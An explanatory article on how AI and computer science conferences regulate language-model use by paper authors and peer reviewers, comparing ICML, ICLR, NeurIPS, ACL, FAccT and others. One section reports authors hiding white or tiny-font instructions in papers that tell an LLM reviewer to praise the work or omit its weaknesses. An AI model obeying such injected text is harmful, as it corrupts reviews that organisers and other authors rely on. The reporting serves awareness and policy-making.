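# Restrictions on large language models in AI conference papers and peer reviews

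## How AI conferences choose papers and why they restricted language models

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and writes text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Computer science researchers use LLMs to write code, to draft and polish papers, and to help review other researchers' papers. From 2025 on, the main AI and computer science conferences wrote rules about these uses for authors and for peer reviewers, the fellow researchers who judge whether a paper should be accepted. By early 2026, several conferences had banned some or all of these uses. Organisers, authors and reviewers still disagree about what the rules should forbid, whether anyone can enforce them and whether they improve reviews.

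In most sciences, researchers present work at a conference before publishing it in a journal, and often only a short abstract is needed to get in. In computer science, the conference paper is usually the final publication. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that many computer science conferences review full papers, and that researchers often rate them as highly as journals or higher. They studied the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field along with NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

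Researchers' careers depend on acceptance at these conferences. According to the program chairs of ICLR 2027, the researchers who run that conference's paper selection and set its rules, institutions award jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power partly on the basis of acceptance. Policymakers and businesses who cannot assess the research themselves also treat acceptance as a mark of credibility. The chairs divide the reviewer's task into two judgements. The first is correctness, or whether convincing evidence supports the main claims, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check. The second is significance, or whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which the chairs call "entirely subjective". Much of the argument over LLMs in reviewing is about which of these judgements, if either, a reviewer may delegate to an LLM.

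### From submission to decision

Authors upload a complete paper by a deadline. At most of the large AI conferences, authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. Software then matches papers with reviewers. AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, treats this as an optimisation problem in which every paper must receive a fixed number of reviewers and no reviewer may receive more than a set maximum. In the first phase of its 2026 round, it assigned one senior committee member and three ordinary members to each paper, and it could reject a paper early if the first reviews were overwhelmingly negative.

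Each reviewer reads the paper, writes an assessment, gives scores and recommends a decision. The authors can reply, and the reviewers may revise their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a set of papers, leads the discussion and writes a summary, called a meta-review, with a recommendation. At ICML, senior area chairs then compare the borderline cases, and the program chairs decide. Kim and colleagues count 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and 4 program chairs at ICML 2026, for 24,661 submissions. That is about fourteen papers for every area chair. Those near the top can read only a small fraction of the papers the conference accepts, so the organisers have to rely on the reviews.

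ICLR 2026 was of similar size. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of 19,525 valid submissions, or roughly four reviews per reviewer and four per paper. The conference accepted 5,355 papers and reported an acceptance rate of 27.4%, based on all valid submissions. Authors withdrew about 5,000 papers before a decision, and the conference accepted about 39% of the 13,763 that reached one.

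Reviewing is unpaid, and *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do most of it. Because there are no longer enough volunteers, conferences have turned to reciprocal reviewing, in which an author who submits a paper must review others. ICLR 2027 required at least one qualified author of each paper to promise at least three reviews, and anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers, according to *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (机器之心, 2026). Papers with no qualified author were exempt. At the 2026 rate of about four reviews per paper, three reviews from one author are fewer than that author's own paper needs.

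Reciprocal reviewing requires people who submit papers to review other submissions. Because they are obliged to review, they may be more inclined to have an LLM do it for them. The arrangement also gives organisers leverage to enforce LLM rules, since these reviewers have their own papers under consideration.

Desk rejection means that the organisers reject a paper for breaking a rule or failing a check, without judging its scientific merit. The usual grounds include excess length or an author's name left in the file. ICLR 2026 desk-rejected 779 papers, some of them for references to publications that do not exist. More recently, organisers have begun to desk-reject papers with nothing wrong in them, to punish an author's conduct as a reviewer. ICLR (2025) warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions desk-rejected.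 In March 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced that ICML had desk-rejected the papers of reciprocal reviewers who broke its LLM rules, including papers they had written with co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

Apart from concerns about review quality, conferences restrict LLMs to protect confidentiality. Submissions are often unpublished, and the people best qualified to review them tend to be working on the same problems, so reviewers are expected not to share them. A reviewer who pastes a submission into a commercial chatbot gives a copy to a company, which may store the text or train a later model on it. Where ICML 2026 allowed reviewers to use LLMs, it required tools that do not train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it. The organisers conceded that this definition of privacy was "an oversimplification".

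The organisers of STOC, one of the two or three leading conferences in theoretical computer science, posted every submission for 2027 publicly. They said one reason was to let reviewers use LLMs without breaching confidentiality. Confidentiality is therefore a reason to ban reviewers from using LLMs only at conferences that keep submissions secret.

Keeping names secret also matters. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, a malicious user exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's reviewing, and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed at once. ICLR reset all scores to their values before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and gave every submission a new area chair. In the same weeks, it was also dealing with complaints about machine-written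 reviews.

### More papers than reviewers can read

The number of submissions has grown faster than conferences can find qualified people to read them.

| Conference | Submissions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 6,538 (2023); 24,661 (2026) | Kim and colleagues |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | 3,182 (2023); 6,730 (2026) | Kim and colleagues |
| ICLR | about 12,000 (2025); 20,000 (2026); 60,000 (2027) | STOC |
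| AAAI | nearly 29,000 (2026), about twice the year before | Verma |

These totals depend on when one counts. AAAI later reported nearly 26,000 submitted papers for 2026, and it matched 22,495 with reviewers in the first phase. Submissions have grown by any of these counts. At four reviews each, 60,000 papers would need about 240,000 reviews, more than three times what ICLR gathered in 2026. When AAAI's submissions doubled, it tripled its program committee to 28,000 people. A larger committee produces more reviews, but the ICLR 2027 chairs warn that researchers at the very start of their careers may lack the expertise to spot common mistakes in an experiment or to tell whether a finding is new.

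It is harder to say how much of this growth comes from LLMs. The ICLR 2027 chairs write that much of it came before AI tools could contribute substantively to research, because machine learning was attracting newcomers faster than it produced experts. They see a change in the most recent rise, much of which comes from papers with no author qualified to review. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The chairs say that many of these papers clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, but that many others were excellent.

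Theoretical computer science gives a clearer hint that AI is increasing submissions. STOC received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Submissions to two neighbouring theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, then rose by 50% and 66% in a single year for their 2027 editions, and STOC's organisers began to allow for 1,200 to 1,600 of their own. A slow influx of newcomers does not easily explain this jump. STOC's organisers attributed it to AI tools that let authors make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area.

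The most systematic evidence on individual researchers' output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv (computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To find LLM use, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They counted a later abstract as LLM-assisted if its vocabulary was similar enough to that of the rewritten ones. They treated a researcher as an adopter from the month of their first such paper, and compared adopters' output before and after that month with the output of similar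 researchers who showed no sign of LLM use.

Researchers who adopted LLMs went on to post 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. Across groups, the estimated increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% on bioRxiv for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern fits the explanation that LLMs save the most time for people who have to write in a second language.

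These figures do not show how much LLMs contributed to the boom at AI conferences, because Kusumegi and colleagues left the core subfields of AI out of their sample. They did so to avoid mistaking the growth of AI research for an effect of LLMs. Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* cites a rise in productivity of "as much as 89.3%" as one reason why ICML 2026 received more than twice as many papers as the year before, but that figure is for one group of biologists. The study also does not establish that LLMs caused the rise. A researcher entering a productive spell may take up an LLM because of it, and the more papers someone posts, the more chances the detector has to flag one.

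Submissions to ICML grew by a factor of almost 3.8 between 2023 and 2026. Even if the arXiv estimate were causal and held for every ICML author, a 36% gain per author would leave a factor of nearly 2.8 unexplained. Part of that must come from growth in the number of authors. Better models may also have contributed, since the data behind the estimate end in June 2024, before the release of models that reason at length or carry out research tasks on their own.

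The study also found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so the pattern also appears in machine learning. Reviewers used to be able to treat polished, difficult writing as a rough sign of careful work. That sign is misleading for LLM-assisted papers, so reviewers have to check the substance of more papers in the same amount of time.

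Under this workload, some reviewers began using LLMs, as authors had. Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. ICLR's chairs worried that many reviewers were using LLMs "to offload their reviewing responsibilities", but they did not want to punish anyone for getting help with wording.

### What a "ban" can mean

The general press began covering the subject in early February 2026, with a report by Melissa Heikkilä in the *Financial Times*. *Scientists push for stricter AI disclosure amid "slop" explosion in papers*, a news item from around the same time, summarizes an unnamed report that is probably hers. It mainly covers ICLR and NeurIPS. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, found it ironic that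 other sciences were enthusiastic about AI when her own field "has gone through this chaotic experience". Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the same university, asked why society should trust scientists who publish low-quality papers that are wrong.

The other two commentators were milder. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, listed made-up references and incorrect figures as warning signs and said arXiv can temporarily ban authors caught with them. He also said that papers from China had become better written, probably because of language tools. Kevin Weil, head of science at OpenAI, said the technology could be a "massive accelerator" but that researchers still have to check its output.

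The restrictions described above are ICLR's. Papers that conceal extensive LLM use risk rejection, and reviewers who submit poor LLM-generated reviews risk penalties, including having their own papers rejected. Authors may use LLMs if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. People still talk about conferences "banning" LLMs, but they use the word for very different rules.

ICML 2023 was the first AI conference to restrict LLMs, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Its policy for authors prohibited LLM-generated text in submitted papers unless the text was part of the experiments. The chairs then explained that authors could still use an LLM to edit their own writing.

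ICML 2025 prohibited reviewers from using LLMs at all, but the ban applied only to reviewing.

In August 2025, ICLR published rules for its 2026 conference that allowed both authors and reviewers to use LLMs. When ICLR restated the rules that November, it said that authors and reviewers must disclose any LLM use, are responsible for whatever the model produces, and must not make false claims or fabricate data, with or without an LLM.

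After two small surveys of the previous year's reviewers, ICML 2026 then replaced the single rule for reviewers with two policies for ordinary papers. Some papers were reviewed under a conservative policy, which allowed no LLM use, and others under a permissive policy, which let reviewers use LLMs to help understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. According to Kim and colleagues, most computer science conferences with a rule for reviewers have adopted something close to one of these policies. ICML 2026 sent position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting a new technical result, to a separate pool of reviewers, who were still not allowed to use LLMs at all.

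## Deciding what authors may do with a language model

Conference organisers have to decide which uses of an LLM to allow and which ones authors must report. For its 2026 position paper track, NeurIPS accepted only papers that people had largely written themselves, while authors in the main track that year could use whatever tools they liked. Most other large conferences have rules somewhere between these two.

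### The rules, from strictest to loosest

In the position paper track, NeurIPS required the final paper to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used "only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors could still use AI tools in the research behind the paper. At submission, they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had complied. The chairs later rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for breaking the rule.

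"Copy-editing" can mean many things, and the chairs conceded that their terms were "inherently ambiguous". When they announced the rejections, they published a list of uses sorted by whether the rule allowed them. Proofreading and light polishing were clearly permissible. Generating a passage from a one-sentence plan, letting an LLM change the paper's reasoning, and making small edits to a passage that an LLM had written were clearly not. The chairs placed heavy line editing, reorganising an argument, text that a person and an LLM revise in turns, and translation in between. Authors saw this list only after they had submitted, and had only one phrase to go by until then.

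FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, also "prohibits the use of LLMs to generate text for publications" in its guide for authors (FAccT, 2026). Authors may use an LLM for formatting, grammar or fluency if they disclose it. Every paper must include a statement on generative AI, even if the authors used none, and FAccT may desk-reject a paper whose authors fail to disclose their use. FAccT (2025) stated the ban more mildly in a blog post, which said that authors could not use generative AI to "wholesale generate text". An author who had an LLM write two sentences would break the guide's rule but probably not the blog post's. The ban was still in the guide after FAccT updated it in August 2026.

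The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Policy on Using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, which covers both conferences and journals, sets a narrower ban. The society considers it unacceptable "for any section of a manuscript to be entirely produced using an LLM". Read literally, this lets an LLM write most of a section if the authors write or rework the rest.

ICLR 2026 allowed authors to use LLMs but required that "any use of an LLM must be disclosed", both in the paper and on the submission form. The rule covered writing, from improving grammar to drafting whole sections, as well as research ideas, experiment code and data analysis. Even if an LLM produced an entire piece of research, the chairs asked only that a human author be accountable for it. In AAAI publications, using an AI system is similarly "only allowed if its role is properly documented in the manuscript".

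The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing, draws finer distinctions. ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that reviews papers for its conferences, has authors report their use of AI in a checklist and sorts that use into six cases. Authors need not report spelling and grammar checkers or predictive keyboards. They may also have an LLM generate "low-novelty text", meaning text about existing ideas, but they must mark where they used it, convince reviewers that they checked it, and cite the relevant work. They must also disclose any idea from an LLM that would have earned a human colleague an acknowledgement. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) gives a sample disclosure, "Section 3 was written with inputs from ChatGPT."

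ICLR moved in the same direction for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose LLM help with hypotheses, proofs, experimental design, implementing methods, interpreting results and translation. It only recommends disclosing help with drafting parts of the paper, summarising earlier research or making the text more readable. ICLR does not explain why authors must disclose that an LLM translated their own sentences but need not disclose that it drafted a section from scratch.

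In May 2026, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of FAccT and many other conferences, stopped requiring authors to disclose AI help with writing. Its earlier policy, reproduced in RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, let authors generate content if they disclosed it fully. The new policy, quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, instead requires authors to describe in their methods section any AI they used in the research itself, including in code, data, analysis and figures. ACM conferences can still set much stricter rules, and FAccT kept its ban on generated text.

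The ICML 2026 call for papers allows authors to use LLMs "to assist in writing or research" as long as they take "full responsibility for all content in their paper". It does not ban generated text or require disclosure, but it encourages authors to explain notable uses in their research methods.

Some press reports describe this rule differently. The Biggish's *AI conferences tighten LLM-generated paper bans as submissions flood review systems* says ICML 2026 is maintaining "its prohibition on entirely LLM-generated paper text" and permits LLMs only for editing or experimental analysis. Those are the terms of the 2023 rule, which The Decoder quoted at the time. The 2026 call for papers contains no such ban. ICML also makes authors responsible for "any content generated by AI tools", which suggests that papers may contain such content.

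An old sentence on ICML's website may have added to the confusion. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* describes a submission as "entirely written by the authors of the paper". The next sentence is about citing and quoting other people's work, so this is a rule against plagiarism. ICML had used the same words for its 2025 conference.

ICML did not define "assist", and its rule still leaves room to reject a paper written entirely by an LLM. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues list "low-quality AI-generated content" among the abuses of peer review that can lead to desk rejection. The content must be both low-quality and AI-generated to fall into this category, and ICML has no penalty for good machine-written text.

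The NeurIPS 2026 main track had the most relaxed wording. Authors were "welcome to use any tool they wish for preparing and writing the paper", provided that all the content was correct and original (NeurIPS, 2026). They had to describe their use of an LLM only if it was an important, original or non-standard part of their method. They did not have to mention using one for editing or basic help with code.

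### The same four uses under each rule

A Korean-speaking author might use an LLM to correct the grammar of English text she wrote, translate passages she wrote in Korean, turn her notes into a first draft, and generate the related-work section, which compares her paper with earlier research.

| Rule | Grammar fixes | Translation | First draft from notes | Generated related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
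| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | Allowed, must report | Borderline | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| FAccT 2026 | Allowed, must disclose | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| ICLR 2026 | Allowed, must disclose | Allowed, must disclose | Allowed, must disclose | Allowed, must disclose |
| ACL Rolling Review | Allowed | Allowed, must disclose | Allowed, must disclose | Allowed, must mark, check and cite |
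| ICLR 2027 | Allowed, disclosure recommended | Allowed, must disclose | Allowed, disclosure recommended | Allowed, disclosure recommended |
| ICML 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| NeurIPS 2026 main track | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Several of these entries are interpretations. FAccT's guide, for example, does not mention translation. An LLM that translates a passage produces every word of the English text, which seems like generating it, but translation also helps with fluency, which FAccT allows. A cautious author would ask the chairs whether translation is permitted.

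None of ACL's six cases exactly fits an LLM writing a first draft from an author's notes. The ideas are new, so the draft is not low-novelty text, but they come from the author, so the case of an LLM supplying new ideas does not apply either. This gap is surprising, since writing up notes is one of the most obvious uses of an LLM. For this use, the table follows ACL's general requirement that authors disclose generated content.

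Conferences also disagree about how serious it is to generate a related-work section. The cryptography conference Asiacrypt treats it as less serious. Its *Policy on use of AI tools by authors* describes generating parts of such a section as "fundamentally different than generating novel results or interpretations". ACL's category of low-novelty text rests on the same idea, that who wrote a text seems to matter less when it claims little that is new.

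But the related-work section is also where an LLM is most likely to invent references. NeurIPS notes many cases of made-up citations in literature reviews and counts them as violations of its code of conduct. The section also affects how reviewers judge significance, because authors use it to explain what is new about their work. If an LLM leaves out the closest earlier paper, a reviewer who does not know that paper may overrate the submission. The author would be to blame for the omission under all seven rules.

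### Authorship and responsibility

None of these conferences accepts an LLM as an author, mainly because an LLM cannot be held accountable for a paper. ACL allows that a model might suggest ideas worthy of co-authorship, but Cahill and colleagues require an author to meet four conditions: contribute substantially to the research, draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to answer for its accuracy and integrity. An LLM might meet the first two, but it cannot answer for the paper. AAAI gives the same reason, writing that accountability "cannot be effectively applied to AI systems", and adds that authors may not cite an AI system as a source.

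The human authors are therefore responsible for every mistake the model makes. If an LLM puts a falsehood or a plagiarised passage into a paper, ICLR treats it as the authors' own breach of its Code of Ethics. FAccT calls authors "non-delegably responsible" for the content. ACM may reject a paper for such problems or retract it after publication. EACL 2027, a conference of ACL's European chapter, says it may bar all of a paper's authors from presenting work at that conference and the next if nobody can verify even one of the paper's references.

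The principle that authors are responsible for errors is easy to agree on because it does not depend on how they worked. A conference has to establish only that a sentence is false, not whether an LLM wrote it. This works well for invented references, which anyone can look up, but less well for a slightly inaccurate account of an earlier paper or a plausible argument that none of the authors thought through.

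### Instructions hidden in papers

ICML, ICLR, ACL Rolling Review and the NeurIPS main track also forbid authors from hiding instructions in a paper for an LLM that might review it. Computer scientists use the term "prompt injection" for placing text where a model will read it and may follow it. The author might print the text in white on a white background, or in a font too small to notice. A reviewer who gives the file to an LLM then passes on the instruction without seeing it.

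An investigation by Nikkei Asia made the practice widely known in July 2025. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* recounts that Nikkei's reporters found such text in 17 English-language preprints on arXiv, most of them in computer science. The authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China. The hidden text contained instructions for any LLM reading the paper to judge it favourably or to leave out its weaknesses.

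Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* reports that some of the researchers said they were acting against reviewers who relied on AI. This defence is weak because exposing such reviewers requires an instruction that leaves a recognisable trace in the review, and an instruction to praise the paper leaves none. If the instruction works, the author also gains from the misconduct it was supposed to expose.

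In a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* in July 2025, the organisers wrote that banning that year's reviewers from using LLMs did not excuse hidden instructions, even if the ban should have made them ineffective. They reasoned that an author who tries to bribe a reviewer is guilty of misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes. But they accepted hidden text meant to detect LLM use by reviewers, a method that ICML itself adopted in 2026.

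By then ICML had already made its decisions for 2025. The organisers searched the submissions and found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They kept these papers in the conference because it was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board.

ICML set much harsher penalties for 2026. Under its current ethics rules, prompt injection can lead to the rejection of every paper an author has submitted, whether or not all the authors knew about it. Agarwal and colleagues addressed their warning to the heads of research groups. An author of ten papers could lose all ten because a student added one line of white text. The organisers hope this will make senior authors check what they submit, but they may also punish people whose only mistake was to trust a colleague.

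Other conferences base their bans on different rules. ICLR treats a hidden request for a good review as attempted collusion between author and reviewer. If the request succeeds, both are accountable, because the reviewer is responsible for whatever the LLM wrote. ACL Rolling Review requires all of a paper's text to be visible to human readers and addressed only to them, and ACL may retract a published paper that tries to manipulate a machine. Read literally, the ACL Rolling Review rule would also stop an author from adding a harmless hidden instruction to catch reviewers who use LLMs, which the ICML organisers were willing to accept in 2025.

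It is unclear how often LLMs follow such instructions when they review a paper. Conferences that ban the instructions punish the attempt whether or not it works.

### Arguments for and against machine-written prose

The bans on hidden instructions have met little opposition, but researchers disagree about whether conferences should restrict generated prose at all.

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track write that generated text is "often slick" but can stray far from what the authors meant. If authors submit it without checking it, the reviewers have to work out whether the claims are sound, which was the authors' job. Each paper has four reviewers, so an author who saves an afternoon by skipping the checks may take an afternoon from each of them.

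The chairs accept that authors can use an LLM responsibly, by checking every line and using the model only to rephrase their own ideas, but a reviewer cannot tell such a paper from one that nobody has checked. The chairs considered it insufficient for authors to declare that they had checked everything, because so many papers seemed to break the rule.

Readers have never been able to see how carefully an author checked a paper. People also write careless papers by hand, and senior researchers sign papers they have barely read. But writing eight pages used to take long enough to limit how many careless papers one person could submit, and it forced at least one author to think about each sentence. An LLM removes both constraints. Conferences can also control the volume of papers by limiting submissions, so the only reason to care who wrote the prose is that no author may have thought about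 each sentence.

The NeurIPS chairs also worry that if a generated text turns out to be good, it is unclear who deserves the credit. This argument is weaker, because ACL's conditions allow an author either to draft a paper or to revise it critically, so someone who thoroughly reworks a machine's draft qualifies. Credit becomes doubtful when the ideas came from the machine too, and a rule about prose does not address that. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) considers credit among the usual reasons for requiring disclosure. It concludes that these reasons do not hold for help with writing, and that compulsory disclosure of such help is unnecessary and counterproductive.

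Opponents of strict rules would rather judge papers by their quality. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) says in its subtitle that the problem is unaccountable papers, not AI-written ones. This is hard to dispute in principle, since a result is no less correct or important because an LLM described it. But judging quality takes reviewers' time, which conferences lack. Reviewers also can no longer save time by treating polished prose as a sign of care, given what Kusumegi and colleagues found.

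A ban on generated prose helps with this only if organisers can recognise machine-written text with less effort than reviewers need to recognise a bad paper. Even then, organisers will reject some sound papers along with the careless ones. Much of the case for strict rules therefore depends on how well the available detectors work.

Researchers who write in a second language have the most to lose from strict rules, since LLMs seem to save them the most time. But even the NeurIPS position paper track and FAccT allow help with grammar, which weakens this objection. ACL had already classed such tools with spell checkers in 2023. The objection is stronger for translation. An author who thinks through and writes every sentence in Korean has done everything the NeurIPS chairs want from an author, even if a machine then produces every word of the English text. The chairs called this case borderline.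 A rule meant to ensure that authors stand behind their claims ought to allow it explicitly.

Disclosure can also harm the same people. A workshop at FAccT 2026, *Who bears the cost of honesty?*, started from growing evidence that people who reveal their use of AI are stigmatised for it, and that the stigma falls disproportionately on minority groups. If reviewers mark down papers that disclose translation, ICLR's 2027 rule disadvantages authors who need translation and say so, while native speakers who had an LLM draft their text may stay silent. A conference could reduce this problem by keeping disclosures from reviewers until they have submitted their scores. But FAccT requires disclosure partly to help reviewers evaluate what the authors contributed, and they could not use a disclosure in their scores if they saw it only afterwards.

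A ban on generated prose is hardest to reconcile with the use of LLMs for coding. AI conferences broadly accept that researchers write code with LLMs, and even the NeurIPS position paper track allowed AI tools in the underlying research. Authors can run and test code, which is one argument for treating it differently from prose, but code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. Reviewers are also less likely to notice an error in code than one in the prose, because authors submit code as supplementary material, which NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read.

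If the main concern is that nobody has checked an LLM's output, conferences should ask more questions about code and data analysis than about prose. ACM's May 2026 policy does this by requiring authors to disclose LLM use in research but no longer in writing. ICLR's 2027 list mostly follows the same order, but it is not always clear how to apply it. ICLR requires authors to disclose that an LLM helped "implement methods" but only recommends disclosing that it helped "create or edit software code", and in machine learning these are often the same activity.

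Position papers have no experiment or proof behind the text, so a reviewer who doubts a sentence has only the written argument to judge it by. If the authors did not work out that argument themselves, little of the paper is theirs. The NeurIPS chairs relied on this point to justify a stricter rule for "argumentative work". It supports the rule for their own track much better than it would for the main track.

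## Deciding what reviewers may do with a language model

Most conferences restrict reviewers more than authors. NeurIPS 2025 let authors use any tool to write a paper, but told reviewers not to share submissions with "anyone or any LLMs". Reviewers handle other people's unpublished work and stay anonymous to the authors, while an author who uses an LLM is working on her own paper and will put her name on it.

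### Four kinds of rule

Kim and colleagues compared the 2025 and 2026 rules for reviewers at conferences and journals in machine learning, computer vision, language processing and human-computer interaction, and at two general science publishers. Some venues ban reviewers from using LLMs at all. Others allow LLMs only for editing the reviewer's language, or for editing and explaining background concepts. A smaller number forbid no particular use, but require reviewers to disclose how they used an LLM and to take responsibility for the review.

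The venues with a ban include ICML 2025, the statistics-oriented conference AISTATS, and the three main computer vision conferences, CVPR, ECCV and ICCV. AISTATS has the most complete ban. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) forbid reviewers for the 2026 conference from entering "any content from any submission or review" into a generative AI tool, and every reviewer must confirm on the review form that they wrote the review themselves. A year earlier, AISTATS still allowed reviewers to use these tools for language editing.

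CVPR and ECCV both state in their 2026 guidelines that reviewers may not use LLMs "in any part of the reviewing process", but in their FAQs they let reviewers use an LLM for background research and to check short phrases for clarity. A reviewer who read only the main guidelines would think it a violation to ask a chatbot what a technical term means. In the FAQs, both conferences forbid using an LLM to generate content and sharing "substantial content" from the paper or the review with it, which rules out having an LLM translate a review.

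The two conferences also differ on how much LLM help makes a review "highly irresponsible". CVPR's rule covers reviews that an LLM generated or "substantially assisted", while ECCV's leaves out "substantially". Read literally, one ECCV document allows a reviewer to check a phrase with an LLM, and another threatens to reject all of that reviewer's papers for doing so.

CHI, FAccT and other ACM conferences let reviewers use an LLM to improve grammar, spelling or clarity, but not to understand the paper. The journals *Nature* and *PNAS* have similar rules. Individual conferences can be stricter than ACM. ISCA, a computer architecture conference, refers reviewers to ACM's policy in its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* but forbids LLM assistance "in any way whatsoever".

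NeurIPS 2025 also let reviewers use an LLM to understand background concepts, just as they could read a Wikipedia article or talk to a colleague, as long as they did not share the submission. ACL Rolling Review requires reviewers to read the whole paper and to write the content and argument of the review themselves, without having an LLM write a first draft. They may then have an LLM paraphrase their text, and they may use "tools that help to check proofs". Kim and colleagues put both policies in the same group, but checking a proof is much closer to judging a paper than looking up a concept is.

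ICLR 2026 and COLM 2026, a conference on language models, relied on reviewers to disclose their LLM use and take responsibility for it. ICLR did not directly forbid reviewers to generate whole reviews, but warned that those who did would be responsible for any falsehoods in the text and might breach confidentiality. Either offense could lead to the rejection of their own submissions. *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum information conference QIP, states more explicitly that reviewers must evaluate the paper personally but may rely on an AI's analysis if they verify it independently and disclose their use.

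ICLR tightened its rule for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits "limited and responsible use". A reviewer who has an LLM generate or edit any part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Only the organisers can see this material. They will treat a substantial mismatch between the original and the final review as misrepresentation, and they suggest that reviewers skip the LLM and submit the original.

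This rule adds little work for reviewers who want help with English, since they have to write down their opinion anyway, but it removes most of the benefit of having an LLM do the thinking. A dishonest reviewer could have an LLM write the "original" assessment too. ICLR forbids this, but would have to detect it to enforce the ban.

### Showing the paper to an LLM and reporting its use

Venues that allow reviewers the same kinds of help from an LLM can still have different rules on whether reviewers may give it the paper. Kim and colleagues point out that ACM conferences and *Nature* both limit reviewers to using LLMs for help with language, but ACM conferences forbid sharing the paper with an LLM, while *Nature* permits it unless the tool is "unsecured or public".

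A rule against sharing the paper does not cover the review, which usually describes the paper's main idea. A reviewer who asks a public chatbot to improve a paragraph about a new method reveals the method to the chatbot's owner. For this reason, ISCA treats a draft review as an indirect disclosure of the paper. ACL Rolling Review forbids reviewers to upload their reviews to a tool that does not preserve privacy, even to improve the wording. NeurIPS 2025 allowed reviewers to check their phrasing with an LLM and only asked them to be careful not to leak anything.

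For 2026, NeurIPS changed its wording from "any LLMs" to "any unsanctioned LLMs". The change allows for an experiment in which NeurIPS gave some reviewers access to an LLM through OpenReview.

Conferences that let reviewers show a paper to only some tools have to define which tools are safe. Cahill and colleagues, who wrote ACL's ethics policy, give as an example of a privacy-preserving tool one that "doesn't store input data". Their example of a tool that doesn't preserve privacy is one that stores the data for a commercial purpose, typically on another company's servers. ICML 2026 accepted tools that store data for a limited time, provided that nobody trains a model on it. Many paid services meet these conditions, but they match neither of ACL's examples exactly, so a cautious ACL reviewer would avoid them.

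ICLR 2026 and COLM 2026 required reviewers to disclose any LLM use, "whether cosmetic or not". ACM conferences allow language editing without disclosure. A rule without exceptions spares reviewers from deciding when an edit stops being cosmetic, though it is of little use to an area chair to know that a reviewer corrected punctuation with an LLM.

| Conference | Polish the review | Explain background concepts | Give the LLM the paper | Disclose use |
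|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISTATS 2026 | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 | Short phrases only | Yes | No | Not stated |
| CHI, FAccT | Yes | No | No | Not required |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Not stated |
| ACL Rolling Review | Yes, in a private tool | Yes | Only in a private tool | Not stated |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Yes | Yes | Only in a private tool | Not stated |
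| ICLR 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only if it stays confidential | Required |
| ICLR 2027 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Required, with the original text |

"Private" here means whatever the conference in question accepts as private.

### Arguments for and against restricting reviewers

One of the two reasons CVPR and ECCV give for their bans is that commercial chatbots put confidentiality at risk. ISCA adds that reviewers must destroy their copies of a paper after reviewing it, which is hard to ensure once a copy is on a company's server. It also says that reviewers could be held liable for a breach.

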